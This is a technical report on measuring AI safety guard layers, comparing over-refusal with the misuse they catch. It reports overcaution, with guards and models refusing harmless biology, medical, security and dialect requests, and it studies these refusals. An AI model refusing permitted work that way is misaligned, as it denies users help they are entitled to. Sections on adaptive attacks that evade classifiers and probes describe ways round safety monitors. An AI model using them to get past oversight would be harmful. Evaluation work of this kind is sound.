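Pairing helps less with refusals, because an unguarded model refuses so few harmless prompts that there is little shared variation to remove. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put a classifier in front of a small Qwen model. Refusals on XSTest's 250 safe prompts rose from 3 to 27, and the classifier caused all 24 extra refusals. They calculated their error bars without pairing, but pairing would have cut the variance of the difference by only about a fifth.

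Task-by-task records also show changes that cancel out in the average. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. A guard layer that alters answers could likewise make one customer's results worse and another's better without changing the average.

### Losses concentrated in one field

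Suppose a guard layer blocks 40% of harmless requests in one field and none elsewhere. If that field makes up 1% of harmless traffic, the layer blocks 0.01 × 40%, or 0.4%, of harmless requests overall. It would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1 percentage point, even though people in that field have 40% of their harmless requests blocked.

Suppose a field makes up about 1% of requests and the safety pipeline blocks about 40% of that field's requests. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include about ten from the field, about four of them blocked. To estimate the field's block rate to within 10 percentage points, a tester needs about 90 of its requests. Collecting that many at random would take about 9,000 requests, so sampling the field deliberately requires far fewer. The tester can then report the loss for each field, or the share of users who lose more than some set amount,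 alongside the average.

Fable's refusals were concentrated in this way even within medicine. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Fable refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Their breakdown implies that it refused about 30% of Step 1 questions, which cover basic science, and about 3% of the rest. A first-year medical student would probably have seen far more refusals than a doctor preparing for a clinical exam.

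The researchers also repeated the 1,115 refused rare-disease cases with a more neutral prompt, and Fable refused 1,011 of them again. It refused 99.7% of the cases from a collection that consists largely of inherited metabolic disorders, but 48.8% of those from a smaller collection. (The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but the counts they imply add up to the 1,011 refusals in the repeat.)

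An undated, anonymous probe, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, sent Fable 120 exam questions. Fable's safeguards blocked all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none of the 45 in maths, philosophy and econometrics. The upper bound on the block rate for those three subjects together is about 6%, so the probe shows a severe problem for biology students but doesn't rule out one for economists.

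Security workers have faced a similar problem with the models' own refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer harder to attack) and none about log analysis. These figures show that refusal rates can vary widely between tasks within a profession, but they come from older models without separate guard layers, so they don't show how often a security engineer would be refused today.

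Such losses are avoidable. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on dangerous and harmless biology questions, and most models answered the large majority of the harmless ones. The researchers conclude that a model can refuse more high-risk requests without refusing more biology in general.

### Languages and dialects

When a tester compares many groups, some will look badly served just by chance. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated ten languages with the same true error rate of 10%. The best and worst languages differed by 9.2 points on average with 100 prompts per language, and by 4.6 points with 400. A tester needs about 200 prompts per language for an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate 10 points worse than the others, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference.

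A low false positive rate can also mean that a guard doesn't understand the language. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on harmless statements that resemble hate speech. The larger of two Qwen3Guard models flagged 26% in English and 20% in Hindi written in Latin letters, its lowest rate in any language. But it missed 77% of the implicitly hateful statements in Hindi, compared with 9% in English. A tester who looked only at false positives would have concluded that the model treated Hindi speakers best. The differences between languages are more informative than the absolute rates, because the guard models were designed to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, and two of the three researchers work for a company that builds moderation systems.

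*BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) tested a guard for Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. With the guard in front of Claude Opus 4.8, the system refused 6 of 15 harmless prompts in standard Bangla (40.0%) and 11 of 15 in regional dialects (73.3%). Opus alone refused none of these prompts. Chance would produce a gap at least this large between standard and dialect prompts about one time in seven. In a larger sample with another model, the refusal rates were 33.3% and 60.7%. However, the dialect prompts came from a hate-speech dataset and weren't translations of the standard ones, so some of the gap may reflect their subject matter.

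The mix of prompts can create a gap between groups even within one language. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. When the researchers compared statements with matching wording, the gap fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 wrongly flagged statements about Black people contained slurs that members of the group use among themselves, and the test included such statements for only some groups. The test's composition explains much of the gap, but the model would still flag messages from people who talk this way.

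Unfamiliar spelling may also explain a dialect gap. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of image generators, describes how to control for this by adding random typos to a standard English prompt until it differs from the original as much as the dialect version does, as measured by a similarity model. If a guard blocks the dialect version more often than the misspelled one, unfamiliar text alone is unlikely to be the reason.

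Results for one language also may not carry over to another model. *IndicJR* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, found that over-refusals clustered in particular combinations of model and language. In some of the refusals, the model wrongly claimed that the user had supplied no text. A company serving speakers of several languages therefore has to test each language on the system it plans to use.

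### What the questions leave out

Multiple-choice tests can miss blocks that depend on the length or detail of an answer. If the model replies with a single letter, an output classifier has almost nothing to check. The anonymous probe found no blocks on 15 multiple-choice questions about computer security. Vals AI's later test of Fable 5.1 triggered fallback on nearly three-quarters of its practical tasks about keeping online services running. The versions and subjects differ, but a company that relied on the multiple-choice result would have badly underestimated the effect on practical work.

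Guessing also hides part of the damage from layers that alter answers. If a layer stops a model from working out the answers to 10% of the questions on a four-option test, random guessing still gets a quarter of those right, so the score falls by only 7.5 points.

A saturated test, on which most models already score near the maximum, can hide the loss from fallback because the weaker model does nearly as well as the stronger one. On MedQA, Fable was right on 96.6% of the questions it answered, and Opus 4.8 was right on 95.0% of the whole test. If Opus had handled the 17.4% of questions that Fable refused, the overall loss would have been only about 0.3 points. On MedXpertQA, a harder medical test, Fable refused fewer questions (12.4%), but the gap between the models was 13.4 points, so the loss would have been about 1.7 points. Both estimates assume that the refused questions were typical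 of their tests.

Most over-refusal tests also use short, single messages. The prompts in XSTest are one sentence long, while the exchanges that Anthropic sampled for its computing estimate averaged about 19,000 input tokens. Long inputs, such as a research paper or a codebase, give a classifier much more text that might trigger a flag. Single-message tests also can't measure the losses that build up over a long agent task.

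### Graders and cautious answers

Researchers set different rules for whether a cautious answer counts as a refusal, so the same reply could fail one test and pass another. Campbell and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it recommended consulting a professional or gave general guidance that avoided specific steps. Cognetti and Krishnamachari searched for 14 refusal phrases and counted most other responses as answers. FalseReject gives credit for careful partial help.

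Phrase searches also make mistakes. One search counted three refusals of harmless prompts by Cognetti and Krishnamachari's unguarded model, but the model had answered one of those prompts, about pineapples joining political parties. Hassan and Hossain limited Claude's answers to 128 tokens, which may have cut off some refusals before the words their grader searched for. The 2.2% refusal rate they report for unguarded Opus on all harmless Bangla prompts could therefore be too low.

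Suppose a grader correctly identifies a share s of real refusals and mistakes a share e of real answers for refusals. If s and e are the same with and without the guard layer, then

measured increase in refusals = (s − e) × true increase

If the grader catches 90% of real refusals (s) and wrongly marks 5% of useful answers as refusals (e), the tester would measure 85% of the true increase in refusals. The larger danger is that the safety layer changes e. A safety prompt might lead a model to add warnings to useful answers, and if that raised e from 1% to 4%, the grader would count about 3 points of refusals that never happened.

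A language model can identify unusual refusals better than a phrase search can, but it may refuse to grade. In the public demonstration described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the automated grader declined to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% on one question. Anthropic found that a rerun would have changed 0.26% of all results, which is about five times the flag rate of its later classifiers.

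Extracting the final answer from a longer response can cause larger errors. When Singh changed only the extraction rule for GSM8K maths problems, one model's measured accuracy on the same outputs rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If a guard layer adds a disclaimer after the answer, a strict extraction rule might record a correct solution as wrong.

People can check a random sample of answers from both versions without knowing which is which. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) used the human judgment whenever a person and an AI judge disagreed about whether a response was a refusal. The tester can then use the errors found in the sample to correct the full results, as long as they estimate the grader's error rates separately for each version.

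### What usage logs don't record

A developer can see from the logs which requests a guard layer flagged, but not what the user would otherwise have achieved. One person might reword a blocked question three times and get an answer on the fourth try, losing only a few minutes. Another might give up after one flag and abandon ten further questions. The second person loses much more, but the log contains three flags for the first person and only one for the second.

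Rewording a prompt often doesn't prevent a refusal. When Campbell and colleagues removed students' statements that they were authorised to do the work, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so most of the refusals remained. Okonkwo and colleagues found that a neutral prompt recovered only 9.3% of the rare-disease cases Fable had refused. Researchers did the rewording in both studies, and frustrated users might do better or worse. A reworded question may also get a less useful answer because the user left out an important detail.

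Users who leave also drop out of the logs. If half the users in the blocked field from the earlier example moved to another product, the overall block rate would fall from 0.4% to about 0.2% without any change to the classifier. A developer can detect this by checking whether flagged users send fewer requests in the following weeks than similar users who weren't flagged. This comparison still leaves out people who heard about the blocks and never signed up.

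The logs also don't include the answers the unguarded model would have given to blocked requests. Without them, a developer knows how many requests it blocked but not how many useful answers its users lost. Cognetti and Krishnamachari avoided this problem by saving the unguarded model's responses to all 970 test prompts before applying any filter. They could then work out the effect of any threshold without running the model again. A developer could do the same with a sample of flagged requests and keep the answers private, though for weapons-related subjects it would be generating and storing material the layer is meant to block. If a layer secretly weakens answers, as Fable's did at launch, users can't report the loss either.

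### When a score expires

A score for a safety pipeline can go out of date even if the model's weights never change. Okonkwo and colleagues published their results in July 2026, before the August update to Fable's biology classifier. Anthropic said the update would give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. The 99.4% refusal rate on rare diseases may therefore have fallen sharply, but nobody can calculate the new rate by applying the 85% drop in biology fallbacks that Anthropic reported, because that figure is an average over different requests. The switch to Opus 5 as the fallback model could also have changed a blended score on questions the classifier still flagged. Retuning can also increase losses, as Anthropic's stricter cybersecurity classifier did in July.

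The anonymous probe warns that its rates are a snapshot, but it gives no date for the test. Its 15 blocks on 15 high-school biology questions suggest that it predates the August update, though a reader can't be sure. It does list the version of Claude Code that ran the test, which narrows down the date. A score that others can interpret later needs at least this information:

- the exact model name, and the date and time of each request, since a provider may retune its classifiers during a long test
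- the version of the classifiers, if the provider publishes one
- whether the tester used an app, the provider's own API or another company's cloud service
- whether fallback was on, and which model answered each flagged request
- the harness and its version, including how often it retries a refused request
- the system prompt, reasoning setting and answer-length limit
- the grading rule for refusals and partial answers

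Testers can also keep a small, fixed set of harmless prompts and rerun it every week. The most useful prompts are those that a classifier only just allows or blocks, because their results are likely to change first when the provider moves a threshold. Borderline prompts aren't typical, so the set can't be used to estimate the average loss, but a sudden change in its results is a reason to rerun the full test.

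The threshold can also look better on the prompts used to choose it than on new ones. Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose a threshold that kept refusals of harmless prompts to 10% or less in one part of their data, but the rate was 14% in the rest. The second part had only about 100 harmless prompts, so chance could explain the difference, but developers still have to test each new threshold on prompts they didn't use for tuning.

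## How should safety be weighed against usefulness when systems are compared?

One guard layer is clearly better than another if it catches more misuse and blocks no more harmless requests. Otherwise the choice depends on how common misuse is and how much worse a missed attack is than a blocked harmless request. Many published rankings omit both quantities, and some of them reverse when a tester changes the threshold, the mix of test prompts or the weights given to safety and usefulness.

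### Threshold curves and frontiers

Suppose a tester has a classifier's scores for a set of harmful and benign requests. At a very high threshold, the classifier flags nothing. As the tester lowers the threshold, the classifier catches more of the harmful requests but also blocks more of the benign ones. Plotting the share of harmful requests caught against the share of benign requests blocked at every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point on the curve is an operating point the developer can choose.

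Some guards have no threshold to adjust. For example, a general-purpose language model acting as a moderator may only answer yes or no. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes changing such a model's instructions to shift its balance between misses and false positives. The researchers tried nine prompts, which gave different combinations of the two errors, and none beat the original prompt on both.

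A tester can compare several systems by plotting them on one chart and finding the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on one measure without doing worse on another. Suppose Guard A catches 90% of misuse and blocks 1% of benign requests, Guard B catches 95% and blocks 4%, and Guard C catches 88% and blocks 2%. Guard C is off the frontier because A does better on both measures. A and B are both on it because B catches more misuse but A blocks fewer benign requests, so the chart alone doesn't show which one to buy.

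The frontier also depends on the measure of usefulness. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) tested five levels of strictness in the rules for agents that use software tools. The three most lenient levels prevented no violations, and agents completed 35.6% of their tasks. The two strict levels compare as follows:

| | Fourth level | Fifth level |
|---|---|---|
| Violations prevented | 59.7% | 68.1% |
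| False block rate | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Tasks completed | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The fifth level prevents 8.4 points more violations than the fourth without adding false blocks, so it is better if usefulness means few false blocks. But it also completes half as many tasks, so the choice is a trade-off if usefulness means completed tasks.

Small gaps on such a chart may also be noise. The Gemini researchers plotted a frontier of compute against error for several combinations of probes and language models, and warned that most of the points had overlapping error bars.

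### What a miss has to cost

Suppose Guards A and B each screen a million requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 90 | 95 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 5 |
| Benign requests blocked | 9,999 | 39,996 |

Guard B misses five fewer harmful requests but blocks 29,997 more benign ones, or about 6,000 for each additional harmful request it catches. It is the better choice only if missing one harmful request is worse than blocking about 6,000 benign ones.

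In general, let π be the share of requests that are harmful, Δd the extra share of harmful requests that the stricter guard catches, and Δα the extra share of benign requests that it blocks. The stricter guard is better if

cost of a miss / cost of a false block > (Δα / Δd) × (1 − π) / π

Here the right side is (0.03 / 0.05) × 9,999, or about 6,000. With the same guards, it would be about 59 if one request in 100 were harmful, and 0.6 on a test set that is half harmful and half benign. On that test set, B would look better to anyone who thinks a miss is at least as bad as a false block.

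The same reasoning applies to setting the threshold for a single guard. A developer who thinks missing one harmful request is as bad as wrongly blocking 6,000 benign ones should keep lowering the threshold until catching one more harmful request would mean blocking more than 6,000 additional benign ones.

No benchmark can determine how bad a miss is. A developer might judge one miss to be as bad as millions of false blocks when the request is for help with a biological weapon, but only dozens when it is for a rude poem. That developer could reasonably choose Guard B for biology and Guard A for everything else. How bad a false block is also varies. If flagged requests go to a fallback model whose answers are worth four-fifths as much, each false block is a fifth as bad as a refusal. Guard B is then worthwhile if a miss is at least as bad as about 1,200 refusals.

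Counting single requests also ignores attackers who try repeatedly. If an attacker makes 20 attempts and each has an independent chance of getting through, at least one gets past Guard A 88% of the time and past Guard B 64% of the time. After 100 attempts, the attacker almost always succeeds against both. If the developer closes an account at its first flag, an attacker who doesn't open new accounts succeeds only if the first attempt gets through, which happens 10% of the time with Guard A and 5% with Guard B. The value of B's extra five points therefore depends on how the developer responds to flags.

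### Single points, areas and weighted totals

The simplest comparison tests each guard at one threshold, often the default of 0.5, so the ranking depends partly on how well that threshold suits each guard. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages, found that the guard models ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B got their best F1 scores at a threshold of about 0.1. Testing them at 0.5 made them look worse than they were.

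A fairer method is to set each guard to block the same share of benign requests and then compare how much misuse each one catches. However, guards matched on one set of prompts may not match on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set two probes to each block 1% of 805 general instructions. On 100 benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, one probe raised the refusal rate from 8% to 15%, and the other raised it to 26%.

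The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But most of the area comes from thresholds that no developer would use. If a developer can tolerate blocking at most 0.1% of benign requests, the usable part of the curve contributes at most 0.001 to the AUC.

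A guard can also become much stricter while its AUC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the underlying language models without changing the probes or their thresholds. In the worst of 18 tests, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the AUC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any test. Harmful prompts still scored above benign ones, but the benign scores had risen past the old threshold. Using stored benign prompts to reset the threshold fixed the problem in all nine tests in the study's first phase, but a developer who monitored only the AUC wouldn't have known a reset was needed.

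F1, which combines precision and recall, depends on the mix of harmful and benign requests. When harmful requests are the class to detect, Guard B scores 0.955 and Guard A scores 0.942 on a test with 100 requests of each kind. On the million requests in the example, A scores 0.018 and B scores 0.005, because B's false blocks far outnumber the extra harmful requests it catches.

Weighted totals make the choice of weights explicit, and that choice can determine which system ranks higher. The Gemini researchers averaged error rates over several test sets, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary requests, 2 for false positives on benign security questions that resemble attacks, and 5 for missed attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 2.04% against 2.21%. An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1, and for the same mistakes Pro had the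 lower error, at 0.94% against 1.32%. Flash missed fewer short attacks (8.6% against 16.0%), while Pro flagged fewer short security questions (6.7% against 14.1%). The researchers raised the weight on missed attacks because the earlier one had led to probes with very high miss rates.

If 100 requests per million are harmful, weights of 50 for false positives and 5 for misses treat one miss as being as bad as about 1,000 false blocks. The weight for false positives is ten times larger, but the weights apply to rates, and there are far more benign requests than harmful ones. In a million requests, one percentage point of misses is one request, and one percentage point of false positives is 9,999. The ratio of 1,000 is well below 6,000, so these weights would favour Guard A.

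### The Jev study

Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability instead of written text. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used it to guard a small Qwen model and asked whether a second check, on the answer, improves the balance between safety and usefulness. Their 970 prompts were 520 from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, and the 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts in XSTest.

The single gate blocks a prompt if Jev's harm score is at least 0.5. The tiered system blocks a prompt at 0.9 or above and passes it below 0.3. For scores in between, the Qwen model writes an answer, and Jev blocks that answer if it scores at least 0.5. The researchers then chose new thresholds for both systems so that each refused 4% of the safe prompts.

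| System | Harmful prompts answered (of 720) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) | Answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 527 | 3 | 0 |
| Single gate at 0.5 | 17 | 27 | 0 |
| Tiered, original thresholds | 40 | 10 | 79 |
| Single gate at 0.765 | 33 | 10 | 0 |
| Tiered, retuned | 28 | 10 | 29 |

With the original thresholds, the tiered system refused 17 fewer safe prompts than the single gate but answered 23 more harmful ones. With its threshold raised to 0.765, the single gate refused the same number of safe prompts as the original tiered system, 10, and answered fewer harmful ones. The tiered system's lower refusal count is therefore not evidence that the second check helped.

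Retuning the tiered system put it ahead again, but by only five harmful prompts out of 720. When both systems could refuse up to 10% of safe prompts, it led by two. The researchers also chose thresholds on 60% of the data and tested them on the rest. On that remaining data, the two systems tied on both measures, and the tiered system sent no answers to the second check.

The researchers also calculated that, without the second check, the original tiered system would become a single gate at 0.9 that answers 47 harmful prompts and refuses 4 safe ones. Adding the check blocks seven of those harmful answers and six safe ones. Lowering the single gate from 0.9 to 0.765 instead also blocks six safe answers, but it blocks 14 harmful ones. The second check may have helped so little partly because Jev was given only the answer, without the user's question. Including both might improve the check.

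The reported gain also depends on the baseline. The researchers' overall score, an average of the F1 scores for harmful and safe prompts, was 0.935 for the original, badly tuned tiered system, 0.949 for the best single gate and 0.951 for the best tiered system. The best tiered system's gain over the original is about six times its gain over the best single gate.

These counts depend on which harmful prompts were used. AdvBench makes up 72% of them and is easy for Jev, with an average harm score of 0.98, compared with 0.87 for XSTest's unsafe prompts. Of the 40 harmful prompts that the original tiered system answered, 37 came from XSTest, so a score on AdvBench alone would have made the system look nearly perfect. Answers to harmful prompts also aren't always harmful. One of the researchers read 40 such answers from the unguarded model and judged six safe.

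The results for Jev may not carry over to other prompts either. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) found that Jev wrongly flagged 27 of 100 benign requests, the most of six systems tested, while GLM-5.2 flagged 9. In the Qwen study, the single gate at 0.5 blocked just under 10% of XSTest's safe prompts. The two studies used different prompts and asked Jev different questions about them, and either difference could explain the gap between the two studies' results.

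### Thirteen guardrails in one ranking

Wang and colleagues propose comparing guardrails on security, efficiency and utility together. They measure security by the share of attacks that end in a harmful answer and the share that the guardrail lets through, efficiency by extra delay and memory use, and utility by the false positive rate. They tested the security of 13 guardrail setups on Llama 3 8B with nine sets of attacks, and measured efficiency and utility on OR-Bench's harmless prompts.

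They rescaled each of the five measures so that the best setup scored 1 and the worst 0, then averaged the five scores to get one ranking. The last column of this table re-ranks the 13 setups from the published scores, leaving out delay and memory.

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks the guardrail passed | Rank on all five measures | Rank without delay and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
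| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 59.7% | 1 | 7 |
| WildGuard, checking answers | 15.8% | 15.8% | 4 | 2 |
| GuardReasoner, checking answers | 14.1% | 14.1% | 11 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner, checking prompts | 13.5% | 28.0% | 13 | 3 |

GuardReasoner, which reasons in writing before it decides, stopped the most attacks when it checked prompts but came last overall. It was slow and used the most memory, and speed and memory together make up two-fifths of the total score, while false positives make up one-fifth. Prompt Guard, a small and fast classifier from Meta, came first even though it let through about 60% of attacks. Llama often refused those attacks itself, and 23.7% of attacks succeeded when there was no guardrail.

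A company with plenty of spare hardware might prefer the last column, while one running a free chatbot on a tight budget might prefer the published ranking. Wang and colleagues say the best choice depends on the deployment, and that Prompt Guard's high pass rate may be a weakness.

Another problem with the rescaling is that each score depends on which other systems are tested. SmoothLLM had the worst attack success rate, at 30.3%, and the next worst was 23.9%. Leaving out SmoothLLM would have made every remaining gap in attack success count about 60% more, which could change how two other guardrails rank against each other.

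### Reading Anthropic's comparison table

Cunningham and colleagues compare four generations of Anthropic's classifiers on robustness, compute use and refusals. They measure robustness by paying people to attack each system and counting serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The table also includes the guarded model and the number of attempts, which the paper gives elsewhere.

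| System | Guarded model | Attack attempts | Weaknesses per million attempts | Traffic refused | Relative computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| First cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

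On these figures, the first cascade beats the older design and the exchange classifier on every measure, although its lead over the exchange classifier in robustness is negligible. The final system has the fewest weaknesses and needs the least computation, but it refuses more requests than the first cascade, so both are on the frontier. The paper concludes that the final system has the best trade-off, which is a judgement that its advantages are worth 140 more refusals per million requests.

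The main constant was the calibration on WildChat, at 0.1% of conversations. For the cascade, the researchers applied it only to the second stage, used alone. They also kept the same subject, weapons of mass destruction, and the same definition of a serious weakness.

The rows also differ in several other ways. The guarded models are different, though the researchers argue that this matters little because their earlier work found that robustness depends mostly on the classifier. For the cascade and the final system, they replaced four of the eight questions and gave attackers the old questions and marking guides to practise on. They also raised the top reward to $35,000. Better-prepared attackers would make the newer systems look weaker than they are, but the new questions may have been easier or harder to get the systems to answer.

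The counts of weaknesses are also small. At the older design's rate, attackers would be expected to find about 3.7 weaknesses in the final system's 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. Chance would produce a gap that large a little less than one time in 20. Even that figure assumes the attempts were independent, but one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea.

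The order changes if robustness is measured by how long attackers take to find a serious weakness. They took 33 hours on average with the cascade and longer with the exchange classifier, so by this measure the exchange classifier was stronger and would move onto the frontier.

### Does safety always cost usefulness?

Lowering a single classifier's threshold to catch more misuse never reduces the number of harmless requests it blocks. But a better classifier can improve both safety and usefulness by catching more misuse while blocking fewer harmless requests.

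Giving the classifier more information can improve the curve. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the answer together with the question, and it had about half the refusals and half the weaknesses of the older design. It used 50% more computing, but the cascade then eliminated that increase. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard had fewer false positives when it read the answer as well as the prompt. The share of attacks it let through fell from 70% to 23%, while the share that succeeded stayed about the same, and users had to wait a little longer.

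A better design can also help without new information. The Gemini researchers used an automated search to find a new kind of probe. It missed 9.7% of short attacks and wrongly flagged 5.4% of short security questions, compared with 13.7% and 11.4% for a simple probe that averages its score over the whole prompt. The new probe made fewer errors on eight of nine test sets. On the ninth, which contained very long, ordinary coding requests, it wrongly flagged 1.7% and the simple probe flagged 0.5%. But the simple probe flagged almost nothing in long prompts and missed 99% of the attacks in them.

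It is also possible to lose usefulness and gain almost no safety. Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an older open model:

| | No safeguards | Guard model alone | All seven safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 74% | 3% | 2.3% |
| Benign prompts refused | 8% | 26% | 83% |

The six extra safeguards reduced successful attacks by less than a percentage point, which could easily be chance, and more than tripled the refusals. The stack refused 23 of the 100 benign prompts that the model answered with any one safeguard alone. Some safeguards changed the prompt or the instructions, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused separately. The benign prompts closely resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Still, a developer who adds up each safeguard's false positives would underestimate the total.

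### Why fixed attacks flatter a system

Many safety scores come from saved collections of attack prompts. People usually wrote those prompts to beat some other system, and a developer may have trained its classifier on the same public collections. A real attacker can see what gets blocked and try something else, so a high score on saved prompts may be weak evidence of how well the guard would block one.

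At the same threshold, the probe the Gemini researchers chose missed 2.4% of attacks that used published techniques and 42.5% of new attacks that another language model had written to disguise the same kind of request.

An average can hide a guardrail's failure against one kind of attack. When GuardReasoner checked prompts, attacks succeeded an average of 13.5% of the time across Wang and colleagues' nine attack sets. The average was 3.7% on eight of the sets, but on the ninth, in which an automated attacker adapts over a whole conversation, 92% of attacks succeeded, about the same as with no guardrail. Two of the other eight sets also use attacks that adapt to the target, and GuardReasoner stopped nearly all of those, so testing against one adaptive attack isn't enough.

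Alotaibi and Ahmed found the same problem with the strongest safeguard in their stack. The guard model let through 3% of attacks from one automated attacker and 19% from another that had only a thirtieth of the search budget. One of their probes had an AUC of 0.93 on ordinary harmful and benign prompts but blocked only 30 of 800 prompts from the first attacker.

A guard can also get credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test on Llama 2, which refuses much more readily than Vicuna, the same kind of probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts. The number of successful attacks hardly changed, because Llama 2 would have refused most of those prompts itself. To measure a guard's contribution, a tester has to send the same attacks to the unguarded model.

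Even a test with live attackers depends on how much effort they make. Nobody in Anthropic's reward programme found an attack on the first cascade that got detailed answers to all eight questions, but expert attackers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of work. A safety score is easier to interpret if it is reported with the number of attempts, the hours spent and what the attackers knew about the guard.

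This also affects the choice between Guards A and B. Suppose both catch rates came from saved prompts, and attackers who adapt reduce B's rate from 95% to 88% but leave A's at 90%. Guard A would then catch more misuse and block fewer harmless requests, so it would be the better choice however harmful a miss is.
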